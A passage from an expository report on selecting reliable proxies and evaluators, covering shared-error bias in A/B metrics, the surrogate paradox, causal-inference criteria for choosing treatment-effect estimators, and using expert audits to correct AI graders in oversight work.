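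*The Noise Is the Signal*, by Sandro Provenzano of the online retailer Zalando, examines whether this subtraction improves the ranking. In an example with two candidates, A is the better proxy, with a true covariance of 1.0 against B's 0.8. A also has more shared error, 1.0 against 0.4, so the measured covariances are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the exact shared error leaves the true gap of 0.2 but doesn't reduce the noise from having a limited number of experiments. If the standard error of the gap is 0.4, the biased ranking is right 98% of the time and the corrected one 69%. The corrected ranking would need 16 times as many experiments to be right as often.

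The example assumes that better proxies have more shared error. Provenzano tested this with 262 past experiments and 69 candidate proxies, using profit up to four weeks after each experiment as the north star. He randomly split each experiment's customers in two, then measured the experiment's effect on the candidate proxy in one half and on profit in the other, so that the two measurements shared no customers. Candidates that followed profit more closely across the two halves tended to have more shared error, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But 55 of the candidates were combinations of the other 14, and among those 14 alone the correlation was 0.50, with a confidence interval that included zero.

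Provenzano then built a simulation from the archive's measurements, in which the correct ranking of the candidates was known. The table gives the pair accuracy of four ways to rank them:

| Ranking method | 262 experiments | Unlimited experiments | 262 experiments, no shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.817 | 0.909 | 0.602 |
| Correct only for the candidate's own noise | 0.854 | 0.928 | 0.807 |
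| Subtract the shared error | 0.730 | 0.935 | 0.715 |
| Subtract it and rescale | 0.643 | 1.000 | 0.632 |

At the archive's actual size, removing the bias lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points, even though the simulation gave the corrections the exact amount of shared error. With unlimited experiments, the most thorough correction would be perfectly accurate, and no correction would be the worst of the four options. The last column shows the simulation without the shared error. There, the uncorrected method's accuracy falls to 0.602, below all three corrections, so its earlier lead came from the information in the bias.

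Another method in the simulation, a standard model for combining studies, estimated the true correlations with almost no bias (0.006, compared with −0.187 for the uncorrected method). But it ordered only 72.1% of pairs correctly, while the uncorrected method ordered 81.9% correctly. On average, it found about a third of the five best candidates, and the uncorrected method found two-thirds.

The evidence from real outcomes is weaker. Provenzano ranked the candidates on half of the experiments, then used the other half to measure the average profit effect of the launches each candidate would have recommended. The correlation between ranking and profit averaged 0.249 with no correction, 0.211 after subtracting the shared error, and 0.124 after rescaling as well. No individual method differed statistically significantly from the uncorrected one. The methods fell in nearly the same order as in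 the simulation (rank correlation 0.93), but all of these results come from one archive. A few experiments also dominate the archive, so for a typical candidate its 262 experiments carry about as much information as ten equally influential ones.

### When the bias favours the wrong candidate

Researchers at Netflix have argued for removing the shared error because it can mislead. In their motivating example, users who click more may also buy more, but making headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks while reducing purchases. Clicks are then a bad proxy for purchases even though the two share a lot of error.

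In the two-candidate example, this would mean swapping the shared errors, so that A has 0.4 and B has 1.0. The measured covariances become 1.4 for A and 1.8 for B, so B leads by 0.4 even though it is the worse proxy. With the same standard error, the uncorrected ranking is right only 16% of the time, and further experiments of the same size lower that percentage. The corrected ranking is still right 69% of the time and improves with more experiments.

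In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) measured the bias on 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment from 15 million users to one million, the apparent relationship between a short-term and a long-term metric became about 50% steeper. Subtracting the shared error reduced the bias in the measured covariance by about 63%. Running more experiments wouldn't have reduced the bias, which depends on the size of each experiment.

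Shared error also distorts the test of whether a proxy led to good decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a company uses the same users to pick a winner and to measure its gain, a bad proxy can appear to produce larger gains than a good one. This is the winner's curse, the tendency of the best-scoring candidate to have been helped by luck. The paper's remedy is to pick the winner with some users and measure its gain on others. On 123 Netflix tests, one launch rule looked far better than another until the users were separated, and then the two looked about equal. Provenzano used the same safeguard, without which the uncorrected method's score on real outcomes would have been 0.562 instead of 0.249.

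These findings are compatible with Provenzano's. Subtracting the shared error gives better estimates of how metrics are related, and it gives better rankings if the error favours bad proxies or if there is little other noise. According to Provenzano's reconstruction, the north star had a reliability of at least 0.976 in the simulations that Bibaut and colleagues used to test their correction. Bias is the main problem at that reliability, but noise is the larger problem when reliability is 0.104.

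### When the proxy improves and the goal gets worse

Medicine has the best-known examples of a proxy improving while the true outcome got worse. Doctors knew that patients with frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack died more often, so drugs that suppressed those beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 755 such patients one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 a placebo. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial stopped early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a similar reversal in severe sepsis, where the drug 546C88 helped patients recover from shock within 72 hours but increased deaths.

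Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves a proxy that is positively correlated with the outcome but makes the outcome itself worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that even a strong correlation between proxy and outcome doesn't make the proxy a good one.

The same thing could happen with AI judges. Suppose experts read each verdict with the judge's explanation and decide whether to endorse it. They endorse 60% of the first judge's verdicts. Of these, 80% are correct, compared with 40% of the rest, so the judge is right 64% of the time. A second judge writes more persuasive explanations, and experts endorse 80% of its verdicts. Of these, 70% are correct, compared with 30% of the rest, so this judge is right 62% of the time. For both judges, endorsed verdicts are more often correct than the rest, but the judge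 with more endorsements is less accurate overall.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better proxy values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of proxy values upwards, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same proxy value. The two judges violate the last condition, because the second judge's verdicts are correct less often than the first's, both among verdicts that experts endorse and among those they don't. A lab can't find this out from endorsements alone, because it needs to know how many of the new judge's verdicts are correct.

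### What a lab needs to know about the bias

Before choosing the steady proxy, a lab needs a rough idea of how much the proxy's bias differs between methods, compared with the smallest true gap that matters to it. In the first example, a proxy that scored the better method one point too low ranked the methods correctly 98% of the time when the true gap was 3 points. With the same bias and a true gap of 1 point, it would be right only half the time, and at half a point it would usually be wrong. The lab also needs the standard errors of both proxies, which are much easier to get because it can estimate them from the variation between items.

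The most direct evidence about a proxy's bias comes from past choices whose right answers later became known, but the overall rate of agreement with those answers can be misleading. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions from 14 days of Netflix data with those from 63 days. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the 14-day data identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day data would have led Netflix to launch.

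A lab could also measure each method's bias on tasks with known answers, or on a small set of its real tasks that have trusted labels. Known-answer tasks help only if the bias is similar on the tasks nobody can check. Provenzano's results were mixed when he ranked candidates in one part of the business and tested them in another.

When there are no outcomes to check against, Fernández-Loría and Loría suggest asking whether the same underlying traits affect both the proxy and the target, and in the same direction. They intend this as an aid to reasoning, not a test. An AI judge that checks sources carefully will probably agree with experts more often and also be correct more often. A persuasive style may increase only agreement, so a lab should be wary of using agreement to compare judges that differ mainly in style.

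A short record of past choices gives only a rough estimate of a proxy's pair accuracy. If a steady proxy got 16 of 20 independent choices right, the 95% confidence interval for its pair accuracy runs from 56% to 94%, which includes the 69% that the noisy unbiased proxy achieved in the first example.

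## How does causal inference choose between estimators it cannot check?

Medical statisticians have much the same problem with treatments that AI labs have with judges. They have many methods for predicting how much a treatment will help a given patient, and the methods disagree. They can't check the predictions against patient records, because each record shows what happened with the treatment or without it, never both. So statisticians have spent more than a decade building stand-ins for the missing answer and testing in simulations how well they can pick the best method with each one.

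### The outcome nobody sees

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) studies patients who enter hospital with acute heart failure and then develop kidney injury. Diuretics relieve the congestion but can leave the organs short of blood, so doctors are often unsure how much to give. Suppose the choice is between a high dose (the treatment) and a low dose. Each patient then has two *potential outcomes*, $Y(1)$ on the high dose and $Y(0)$ on the low dose, and the hospital sees only the one for the dose it gave.

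Since nobody can observe $Y(1)-Y(0)$ for a single patient, statisticians aim at its average among patients with the same recorded characteristics $x$. This is the *conditional average treatment effect*:

$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid X=x]$$

An estimator turns patient records into predictions $\hat\tau(x)$ of this effect. The T-learner fits one model to treated patients and another to untreated patients, then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's. The S-learner fits one model with the treatment as an input, then compares its predictions with and without treatment. Using one model reduces noise, but the model may give the treatment too little weight, making the predicted effects too close to zero. *Direct* estimators predict the effect without predicting either outcome.

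The ideal measure of an estimator is its typical distance from the true effect:

$$\text{PEHE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\hat\tau(x_i)-\tau(x_i)\right)^2}$$

PEHE stands for "precision in estimating heterogeneous effects", although a lower value is better. Nobody can compute it outside a simulation, because it contains the true effect $\tau$. Statisticians therefore choose estimators using proxies for this target.

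These proxies rest on two assumptions about the records. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving each treatment, which statisticians call *overlap*. The records must also contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. As Gutman and colleagues stress, no test on the data can confirm that nothing is missing, and if something is missing, adding more patients won't remove the bias.

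Suppose that half of the patients with identical records are frail in a way that doctors notice but don't write down. The high dose raises everyone's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40% for frail patients and from 70% to 80% for the others. If doctors give it to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others, 48% of the patients who get the high dose recover, compared with 62% of those who don't, so the dose appears harmful. An estimator that gives an effect of −14 points would then score better than one that gives the correct +10 on any criterion built from these records.

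### Checking predictions against what happened

The simplest criterion ignores the effect and asks how well an estimator's models predict the outcomes that the hospital did see. With $A_i = 1$ for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ for the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, the *factual* error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(Y_i-\hat\mu_{A_i}(X_i)\right)^2$$

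The factual criterion, which scores models on how well they predict recorded outcomes, can favor a model that gets the treatment effect wrong. *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) points out that a model can predict both outcomes well and their difference badly. Suppose patients recover 60% of the time with treatment and 50% without. One model predicts 63% and 47%, so it is 3 points off on each outcome but gives an effect of 16 points instead of 10. Another predicts 70% and 60%, so it is 10 points off on each outcome but gets the effect right. The factual criterion picks the first model, and more data would make that choice more certain. The criterion also can't score estimators that predict the effect directly, since they don't predict outcomes.

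Another option is to judge an estimator by the decisions it would lead to. Schuler, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects*, describe how to do this. Let $\hat d(x)$ be the rule "treat if $\hat\tau(x)$ is positive", and let $p_i$ be the probability that patient $i$ would receive the treatment they actually got. The estimated value of the rule is

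$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{Y_i\,\mathbf{1}\{A_i=\hat d(X_i)\}}{p_i}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ keeps only the outcomes of patients whose treatment matched the rule, and dividing by $p_i$ makes them stand in for similar patients who were treated differently. The formula can't distinguish between two estimators that recommend the same treatments, however much their predicted effects differ. According to Curth and van der Schaar, these criteria did poorly in Schuler and colleagues' simulations even at finding the estimator with the best decisions.

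### A second estimator as the answer key

A statistician can also fit a new estimator $\tilde\tau$ to held-out patients, treat its predictions as the truth, and select the candidate whose predictions are closest to them. This *plug-in* criterion can score any kind of estimator, but the statistician must first choose $\tilde\tau$, and that choice cannot be checked against the true effects either.

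If $\tilde\tau$ is wrong by an amount $b$ for some patient, the measured gap between candidates $A$ and $B$ is

$$(\hat\tau_A-\tilde\tau)^2-(\hat\tau_B-\tilde\tau)^2 = (\hat\tau_A-\tau)^2-(\hat\tau_B-\tau)^2-2(\hat\tau_A-\hat\tau_B)\,b$$

The last term helps whichever candidate errs further in the same direction as the answer key. Suppose the true effect is 10 points, an S-learner estimates 2 and a T-learner estimates 15. The T-learner is closer. Now suppose the answer key is another S-learner, fitted to different patients, which estimates 3 because it shrinks effects in the same way. The first S-learner appears to be off by 1 point and the T-learner by 12. Using different patients keeps the candidate and the answer key from sharing chance errors, but they can still share errors that come from the method. Curth and van der Schaar call this *congeniality bias*.

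### Labels that are right on average

Pseudo-outcomes give each patient a label without relying on a fitted effect. A single label may be implausible, but the labels average to $\tau(x)$ over similar patients. Wang and Tom (2025) point out in *Model selection with uncertainty in estimating optimal dynamic treatment regimes* that squared error against such labels is unbiased for ranking estimators, as it is against expert scores whose errors average to zero.

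Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ receives the treatment, which statisticians call the *propensity score*. The *inverse-propensity* label uses only this probability and the outcome:

$$\tilde Y_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{AY}{\pi}-\frac{(1-A)Y}{1-\pi}$$

The *doubly robust* label starts from the predicted effect and uses the observed outcome to correct it:

$$\tilde Y_{\text{DR}} = \hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0+\frac{A(Y-\hat\mu_1)}{\pi}-\frac{(1-A)(Y-\hat\mu_0)}{1-\pi}$$

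In one example, patients have a 10% chance of treatment and recover 60% of the time with it and 50% without it, so the true effect is 0.1. A treated patient who recovers gets the label $0.1+0.4/0.1=4.1$, and one who doesn't gets $0.1-0.6/0.1=-5.9$. Neither label could be a real effect, because no treatment can change a chance of recovery by more than 1. But 60% of treated patients get 4.1 and 40% get −5.9, so the labels average to the true effect of 0.1.

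A steadier label fills in the unobserved outcome with a model's prediction. It is $Y-\hat\mu_0$ for treated patients and $\hat\mu_1-Y$ for untreated ones. *Structure-Adaptive Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Kernel Methods* (Kim, 2026) uses this *imputed* label to fit estimators, and it could be used equally well to compare them. The table shows it beside the other two labels. The row on pair accuracy compares an estimator that gives the correct effect, 0.1, with one that gives 0.3.

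| | Inverse-propensity | Doubly robust | Imputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovers | 10 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Treated, doesn't recover | 0 | −5.9 | −0.5 |
| Untreated, recovers | −1.1 | −0.46 | −0.4 |
| Untreated, doesn't recover | 0 | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| Average label | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Patients for 95% pair accuracy | 1,770 | 725 | about 70 |
| Average label if $\hat\mu_1$ is 0.8 instead of 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

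The imputed label looks far better as long as its outcome model is accurate. But if the model wrongly predicts 80% recovery with treatment, the imputed labels average 0.28, and the estimator that gives 0.3 scores best. The doubly robust label still averages 0.1, because the treated patients' outcomes correct the prediction. It also averages 0.1 if the propensity is wrong but the outcome predictions are correct, which is why it is called doubly robust. It can't correct for both errors at once, so with $\hat\mu_1$ at 0.8 and the propensity wrongly set to 0.2, it averages 0.2 and the two estimators tie.

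*Matching* labels each patient with the difference between their own outcome and that of the most similar patient who had the other treatment. When patients either recover or don't, every label is −1, 0 or 1, so the labels appear much less noisy. But as Schuler and colleagues note, close matches are hard to find when the records contain many characteristics. Matching also uses the same patients in several labels. If one patient in ten had the treatment, each treated patient serves as the match for about nine others on average, so the labels carry less information than their number suggests.

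All these methods are easier to apply to a comparison than to a single estimator. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, explain that each estimator's squared error contains the square of the unknown effect, which cancels when one error is subtracted from another. Measuring a single estimator's error reliably requires the outcome models and the propensity model each to become accurate quickly as data accumulate. Because of the cancellation, measuring the difference only requires the product of their errors to shrink quickly, so a good propensity model can make up for a mediocre outcome model. Guo and colleagues also fit the outcome models in a special way that keeps the comparison valid even if those models never become accurate, provided that the propensity model does.

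### The R-loss

The R-loss, which Nie and Wager devised for fitting estimators, avoids dividing by small probabilities. It needs only the propensity and $m(x)$, the average outcome of patients with characteristics $x$ whether or not they had the treatment:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(Y_i-m(X_i)-\hat\tau(X_i)\,(A_i-\pi(X_i))\right)^2$$

In the worked example, $m$ is $0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.5=0.51$. If an estimator gives an effect of 0.1, the implied recovery probabilities are $0.51+0.9\times0.1=0.60$ for treated patients and $0.51-0.1\times0.1=0.50$ for untreated patients, which match the true probabilities. If an estimator gives 0.3, the implied probabilities are 0.78 and 0.48. The R-loss compares these implied probabilities with the patients' actual outcomes.

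In expectation, the R-loss equals a constant plus the average of $\pi(1-\pi)(\hat\tau-\tau)^2$. It therefore gives more weight to patients whose treatment was close to a coin toss, and it can rank estimators differently from PEHE. Suppose half of the patients had a 50% chance of treatment and half had a 10% chance. Estimator A is off by 0.2 in the 50% group and exact in the 10% group. Estimator B is exact in the 50% group and off by 0.3 in the 10% group. A has the smaller mean squared error, 0.020 against 0.045, so it ranks first by PEHE. After weighting, A scores 0.0050 and B scores 0.0041, so B ranks first by the R-loss. Unless everyone had the same chance of treatment, the R-loss has a method-dependent bias with respect to PEHE, in exchange for less noise.

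### Three tests in simulation

To find out which criterion chooses best, researchers simulate both potential outcomes, hide one from the criteria, and then check the chosen estimator's PEHE.

Schuler and colleagues used 16 simulated datasets of up to 3,000 patients, some with randomised treatment and some without. The R-loss did best overall. They advised fitting many different kinds of estimator and using a criterion of this kind to choose between them.

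Curth and van der Schaar studied when each criterion works. They built ten candidates by pairing each of five kinds of learner with two fitting methods, linear regression and boosted decision trees. By default they used 1,000 patients to fit the candidates, 500 to choose between them and 500 to measure the result, and ran each setting 20 times. They varied how complicated the effect was, whether the linear models could represent it, and whether treatment was random.

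No criterion was best in every setting, but pseudo-outcome criteria did best overall, and the R-loss often came closest to the ideal choice. When treatment was not random, pseudo-outcome criteria had a clear advantage if the effect was simple, but the factual criterion did better if the effect was complicated. Plug-in criteria based on T-learners generally did badly.

In the same experiment, Curth and van der Schaar measured congeniality bias, a criterion's tendency to favor candidates built like itself. They counted only the cases in which a criterion missed the best candidate, since picking an S-learner when it is the best choice is not an error. Plug-in criteria built on S-learners disproportionately picked S-learners, and those built on R-learners, estimators fitted with the R-loss, tended to pick R-learners. Pseudo-outcome criteria showed much less of this bias. Criteria that used linear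 regression also mostly picked linear candidates, and those that used trees picked trees, except that pseudo-outcome criteria fitted with linear regression chose trees more often.

They also asked why the factual criterion did worse where it did. Reweighting the patients to correct for non-random treatment made no difference. The factual criterion cannot score direct estimators, but this did not fully explain the result. Pseudo-outcome criteria still found better effect estimators when they were limited to those the factual criterion could score. These better effect estimators predicted outcomes less well, as in the example with 63% and 47%.

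*Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation* (Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test. It compares 34 selection criteria on 78 datasets, with 415 candidate estimators per dataset. Of the datasets, 75 come from the 2016 ACIC competition, and three imitate real data on job training (the two LaLonde sets) and twin births. The table shows relative selection regret, which is how much larger the chosen estimator's error was than the best available estimator's, in relative terms.

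| Criterion | ACIC 2016 | LaLonde CPS | LaLonde PSID | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, T-learner | 56% | 16% | 42% | 31% |
| Plug-in, S-learner | 95% | 90% | 74% | 29% |
| Doubly robust labels | 56% | 16% | 41% | 32% |
| Inverse-propensity labels | 321% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
| Matching labels | 360% | 23% | 50% | 38% |
| R-loss | 400% | 83% | 67% | 60% |

The R-loss, which did best in Schuler and colleagues' test, was the worst of these six on the competition and twins data and the second worst on both LaLonde sets. The T-learner plug-in, among the worst in Curth and van der Schaar's test, tied with the doubly robust labels. On the competition data, even the better criteria chose estimators with about one and a half times the smallest achievable error.

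### Why the tests disagree

Part of the explanation is that most criteria contain fitted models, and some studies fitted them more carefully than others. Mahajan and colleagues used software that searches automatically for the best model and settings, whereas earlier studies had tried a short list by hand. They suggest that this is why plug-in criteria had looked poor before. Their results partly support this. On the competition data, doubly robust labels gave a regret of 56% when their outcome predictions came from T-learner models and 93% when they came from an S-learner model. Plug-in criteria built on the same two kinds of model gave 56% and 95%, so the choice of outcome model mattered far more than the doubly robust correction.

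The number of candidates also matters, because using a noisy criterion to choose among 415 estimators gives many chances to pick one that was merely lucky. Mahajan and colleagues also tried choosing in two steps. They first picked the best version of each kind of learner, using a criterion suited to that kind, and then picked the best of those finalists. This improved the result in 28.7% of cases and never made it significantly worse. On the competition data, the regret of inverse-propensity labels fell from 321% to 141%, and that of a doubly robust estimate of policy value fell from 1,302% to 64%. The regret of the R-loss barely changed, from 400% to 388%. This pattern suggests that luck was the main problem with the noisy criteria and that the R-loss had a more systematic fault, possibly in how it weights patients, though the evidence for this is indirect.

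The simulations also differ. In Curth and van der Schaar's experiment, changing only the complexity of the effect changed which criterion did best. A study's average over many simulations therefore depends partly on which kinds it included. A few very bad runs can also dominate an average of relative regret. On the competition data, the basic policy-value criterion had an average regret of about a billion percent, which can't describe a typical run.

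So probably no criterion is best in all cases. Doubly robust labels have the strongest record across the two later studies, but the case for them depends on well-fitted outcome models.

### From simulated patients to real ones

In all three tests, the correct answers came from simulations. In *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, Panagopoulos (2026) examines whether the estimators that perform best in simulations also perform best on real data, comparing 19 estimators on 112 datasets with simulated outcomes and five with real ones, mostly from marketing. PEHE can't be computed on real data, so Panagopoulos used measures that need only observed outcomes. One of them, uplift at 20%, compares the outcomes of treated and untreated people among the fifth with the highest predicted effects.

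The two kinds of measure disagreed even on the same simulated data. DragonNet, a neural network, ranked first overall on PEHE, but its average rank was 13 on uplift at 20%, and 12.3 and 10.3 on two similar measures. Picking at random from the 19 estimators would give an average rank of 10. Over the full rankings, the measures based on observed outcomes had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.256 with PEHE and related measures, and of 0.355 with one another. Without ties, these correlations mean that two measures put about 63% and 68% of pairs of estimators in the same order.

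Some of this disagreement is harmless, because PEHE and uplift measure different targets. Adding 20 points to every predicted effect ruins an estimator's PEHE but leaves its uplift unchanged, since the same people remain in the top fifth. The figure of 0.355 is also low, so the observable measures are themselves a weak standard. The difference between the two correlations is highly significant ($p = 4.5\times10^{-6}$), but 100 of the 111 datasets behind it are versions of one dataset of 747 people, so it provides little evidence about other data.

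The rankings changed again between simulated and real data, even with the observable measures held fixed. DragonNet and the X-learner, which fills in each patient's missing outcome, had the best average ranks on simulated data. On real data, estimators built on doubly robust labels and the R-loss ranked best. Panagopoulos also compared six estimators on the Criteo advertising data and on a version with the same users and ads but simulated outcomes. T-learners with boosted trees came first in the simulated version and tied for second on the real data, behind an X-learner. These rankings matched more closely than those in the rest of the study, but the comparison changed the measure as well as the outcomes, so it is unclear which caused the remaining difference.

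Panagopoulos concludes that success in simulations is not enough to recommend an estimator, which seems right. But the study can't establish that the real-data rankings are correct. Panagopoulos acknowledges that nobody can tell from real data whether an estimator recovered anyone's true effect, so the disagreement between the simulation and real-data rankings is between two proxies.

### How sure can the choice be?

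A selection criterion always picks one estimator, even when several are practically tied. Guo and Gao (2025), in *Trustworthy Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, instead return a set of estimators that contains the best one with a chosen probability. For each candidate, their method tests whether any rival has a smaller error, using doubly robust labels to estimate the differences. It gives the most weight to the strongest rivals, so adding poor candidates doesn't make the test more conservative. It also fits the outcome and propensity models on different data from those used to set the weights. In a simulation without this separation, the method excluded the best estimator too often.

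Guo and Gao tested the method on seven deliberately similar causal forests, a type of estimator made of many decision trees. They allowed a 10% chance of dropping the best forest. Over 100 repetitions on each of three datasets, the method dropped the best forest 2% to 4% of the time and kept an average of 0.5 to 0.83 others, so it typically left one or two of the seven. A standard correction for multiple tests kept an average of 1.05 to 1.45 others.

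Wang and Tom estimate the uncertainty in the criterion itself. Statisticians usually split the data at random into a part for fitting and a part for checking, repeat this many times and average the results. The averaging removes the luck of the split but not the luck of having sampled these particular patients. If the results of any two splits have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance after $J$ splits is

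$$\text{Var}(\hat R_1)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

where $\text{Var}(\hat R_1)$ is the variance from one split. With $\rho = 0.2$, a hundred splits reduce the variance to 20.8% of its original size, and a million splits would still leave 20%. A statistician who treats the splits as independent will be far too confident. Wang and Tom estimate $\rho$ by cutting the dataset in half and seeing how much the averaged results differ between the halves.

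They also show that the best estimator can depend on how much data there is. In one of their simulations, the ranking of a linear model and a decision tree reversed at around 1,000 patients. The same could happen with oversight methods. A reward model trained on 500 expert comparisons may do worse than a general model with written instructions, but do better after training on 5,000. A lab should therefore compare them at the amount of data it will use.

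When labels are very noisy, even a cautious procedure may not help. Lu and colleagues, whose method selects individual predictions that are safe to use, found that reliable selection can be impossible in principle without subtracting the label noise.

### What carries over to AI oversight

A statistician studying hospital data has to guess why doctors treated some patients and not others, and can never rule out a reason that nobody recorded. A lab avoids this problem when it has experts audit a random share of its judges' verdicts, because it sets each verdict's probability of being audited (the propensity) and no hidden factor can influence which verdicts the experts see. Doubly robust corrections are then right on average, however poor the accompanying predictions are, as long as the experts' labels are right.

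Small audit probabilities shrink the effective sample, though. In Kim's analysis, when patients receive a treatment with probability $\kappa$, the effective sample size is about $n\kappa$, so auditing 2% of 10,000 verdicts gives an effective sample of roughly 200 labels.

A hospital observes whether a patient recovers, and the only missing fact is what would have happened otherwise. A lab that audits AI verdicts observes only an auditor's opinion of them. Causal inference can correct for missing outcomes, but those corrections don't fix outcomes that were recorded wrongly. If experts endorse a persuasive judge more often than a more accurate one, as in the earlier example, random selection and doubly robust labels will only measure the endorsement rates more precisely, and the lab will still choose the less accurate judge.

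Congeniality bias affects AI oversight in almost the same way. A lab that uses a strong AI model as its answer key is using a plug-in criterion, which favors judges that share the model's training or style, as it favored S-learners over T-learners. This bias could explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash placed first against an answer key that came partly from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A lab could easily copy Curth and van der Schaar's check on tasks with known answers. When its reference model picks the wrong judge, the lab would count how often that judge is related to the reference model.

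The overlap assumption also carries over, and it is the hardest one for a lab to meet. Audits provide no information about a kind of item that has no chance of getting a usable label. A lab can raise the audit probability for long or difficult reports by paying for more of the experts' time. For work that no expert can judge, the chance of a usable label is effectively zero whatever the lab spends, so any ranking on that work extrapolates from the tasks that experts could check.

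## How much does a small set of trusted labels add to cheap machine judgements?

A lab that has experts audit a random share of verdicts can also use those audits to correct the grades of a cheap AI model. The model grades every item, and the lab measures its average error on the audited items and subtracts that error from the overall result. The corrected figure is right on average even if the model is biased. This saves more expert labels when the model's grades follow the experts' more closely, but the saving is usually modest when the methods being tested are strong.

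*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a common practice in which developers compare an AI judge with experts on a convenience sample. If the two agree often enough, the developers rely on the AI alone and throw the experts' ratings away.

### Correcting the average error

Suppose a lab wants to know how often a debate protocol reaches the right verdict, and has 10,000 of its verdicts. An AI model, the *grader*, marks each one right or wrong, and experts mark 300 chosen at random. The experts' marks are *trusted labels*, the nearest evidence about the target that the lab can buy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Write $f$ for the grader's mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong), $Y$ for the trusted label, $n$ for the number of audited items and $N$ for the number of unaudited ones. The estimate is

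$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unaudited}} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (f_j - Y_j)$$

Suppose the grader passes 82% of the 9,700 unaudited items. Of the 300 audited items, it passes 249 (83%) and the experts pass 243 (81%). The grader's pass rate is therefore 2 points too high, and subtracting that from 82% gives a corrected estimate of 80%.

Because the audits are random, the grader's average mark has the same expected value on audited and unaudited items. The two $f$ terms cancel in expectation and leave the average trusted label. This works for any grader, including a terrible one, as long as nobody trained or tuned it on the audited labels. (Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, under the name of the difference estimator.)

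A bad grader can still make the estimate noisier. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(f-Y)}{n}$$

compared with $\text{Var}(Y)/n$ for the labels alone. When $N$ is large, the first term hardly matters, so the grader helps if its errors vary less than the labels do. If the marks and labels have equal variance, this requires a correlation above one half.

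*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) limits how much a weak grader can worsen the estimate by multiplying $f$ by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 0 removes the grader from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. With the best weight and many unaudited items, $n$ labels give an estimate as precise as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels would without the grader, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the labels.

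The table compares two graders when the protocol is right 80% of the time. The close grader wrongly passes 3% of all verdicts and wrongly fails 1%. The weak one wrongly passes 11% and wrongly fails 15%.

| 10,000 graded, 300 audited | Close grader | Weak grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labels | 96% | 74% |
| Correlation with the labels | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Standard error, labels alone | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
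| Standard error, full correction | 1.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Standard error, best weight | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Labels needed to do as well without a grader | about 1,140 | about 320 |

The close grader's marks are worth about 840 extra labels, while the weak grader's are worth about 20, and only when weighted correctly. Agreement with the experts is a poor guide to how much a grader adds, since a grader that passed every verdict would agree with them more often than the weak grader does and would add nothing.

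Machine-grading more items soon stops reducing the number of expert ratings a study needs. In Kim's example, $\rho^2$ is 0.7 and the study would need 200 expert ratings without machine grades. With 2,000 machine-graded items it needs 65, and no number of machine-graded items could bring that below 60.

The lab also has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels. For normally distributed data, *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that a grader that correlates with the labels helps only above a minimum number of labels, and that an uncorrelated one always makes the estimate worse. With 300 labels, the error from estimating the weight should be small, but with 20 it could cancel the weak grader's gain.

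### An accurate grader can still scramble the ranking

Trusted labels can be necessary even when the grader is fairly accurate, because scoring against the grader's answers can rank a worse candidate above a better one. Suppose a grader answers 80 out of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and a lab uses its answers as the answer key. One candidate is right on those 80 questions and on 5 more. It agrees with the grader on 95, because both make the same 15 mistakes. A better candidate is right on the same 80 and on 10 more, so it agrees with the grader on only 90, and each further correct answer would lower its score.

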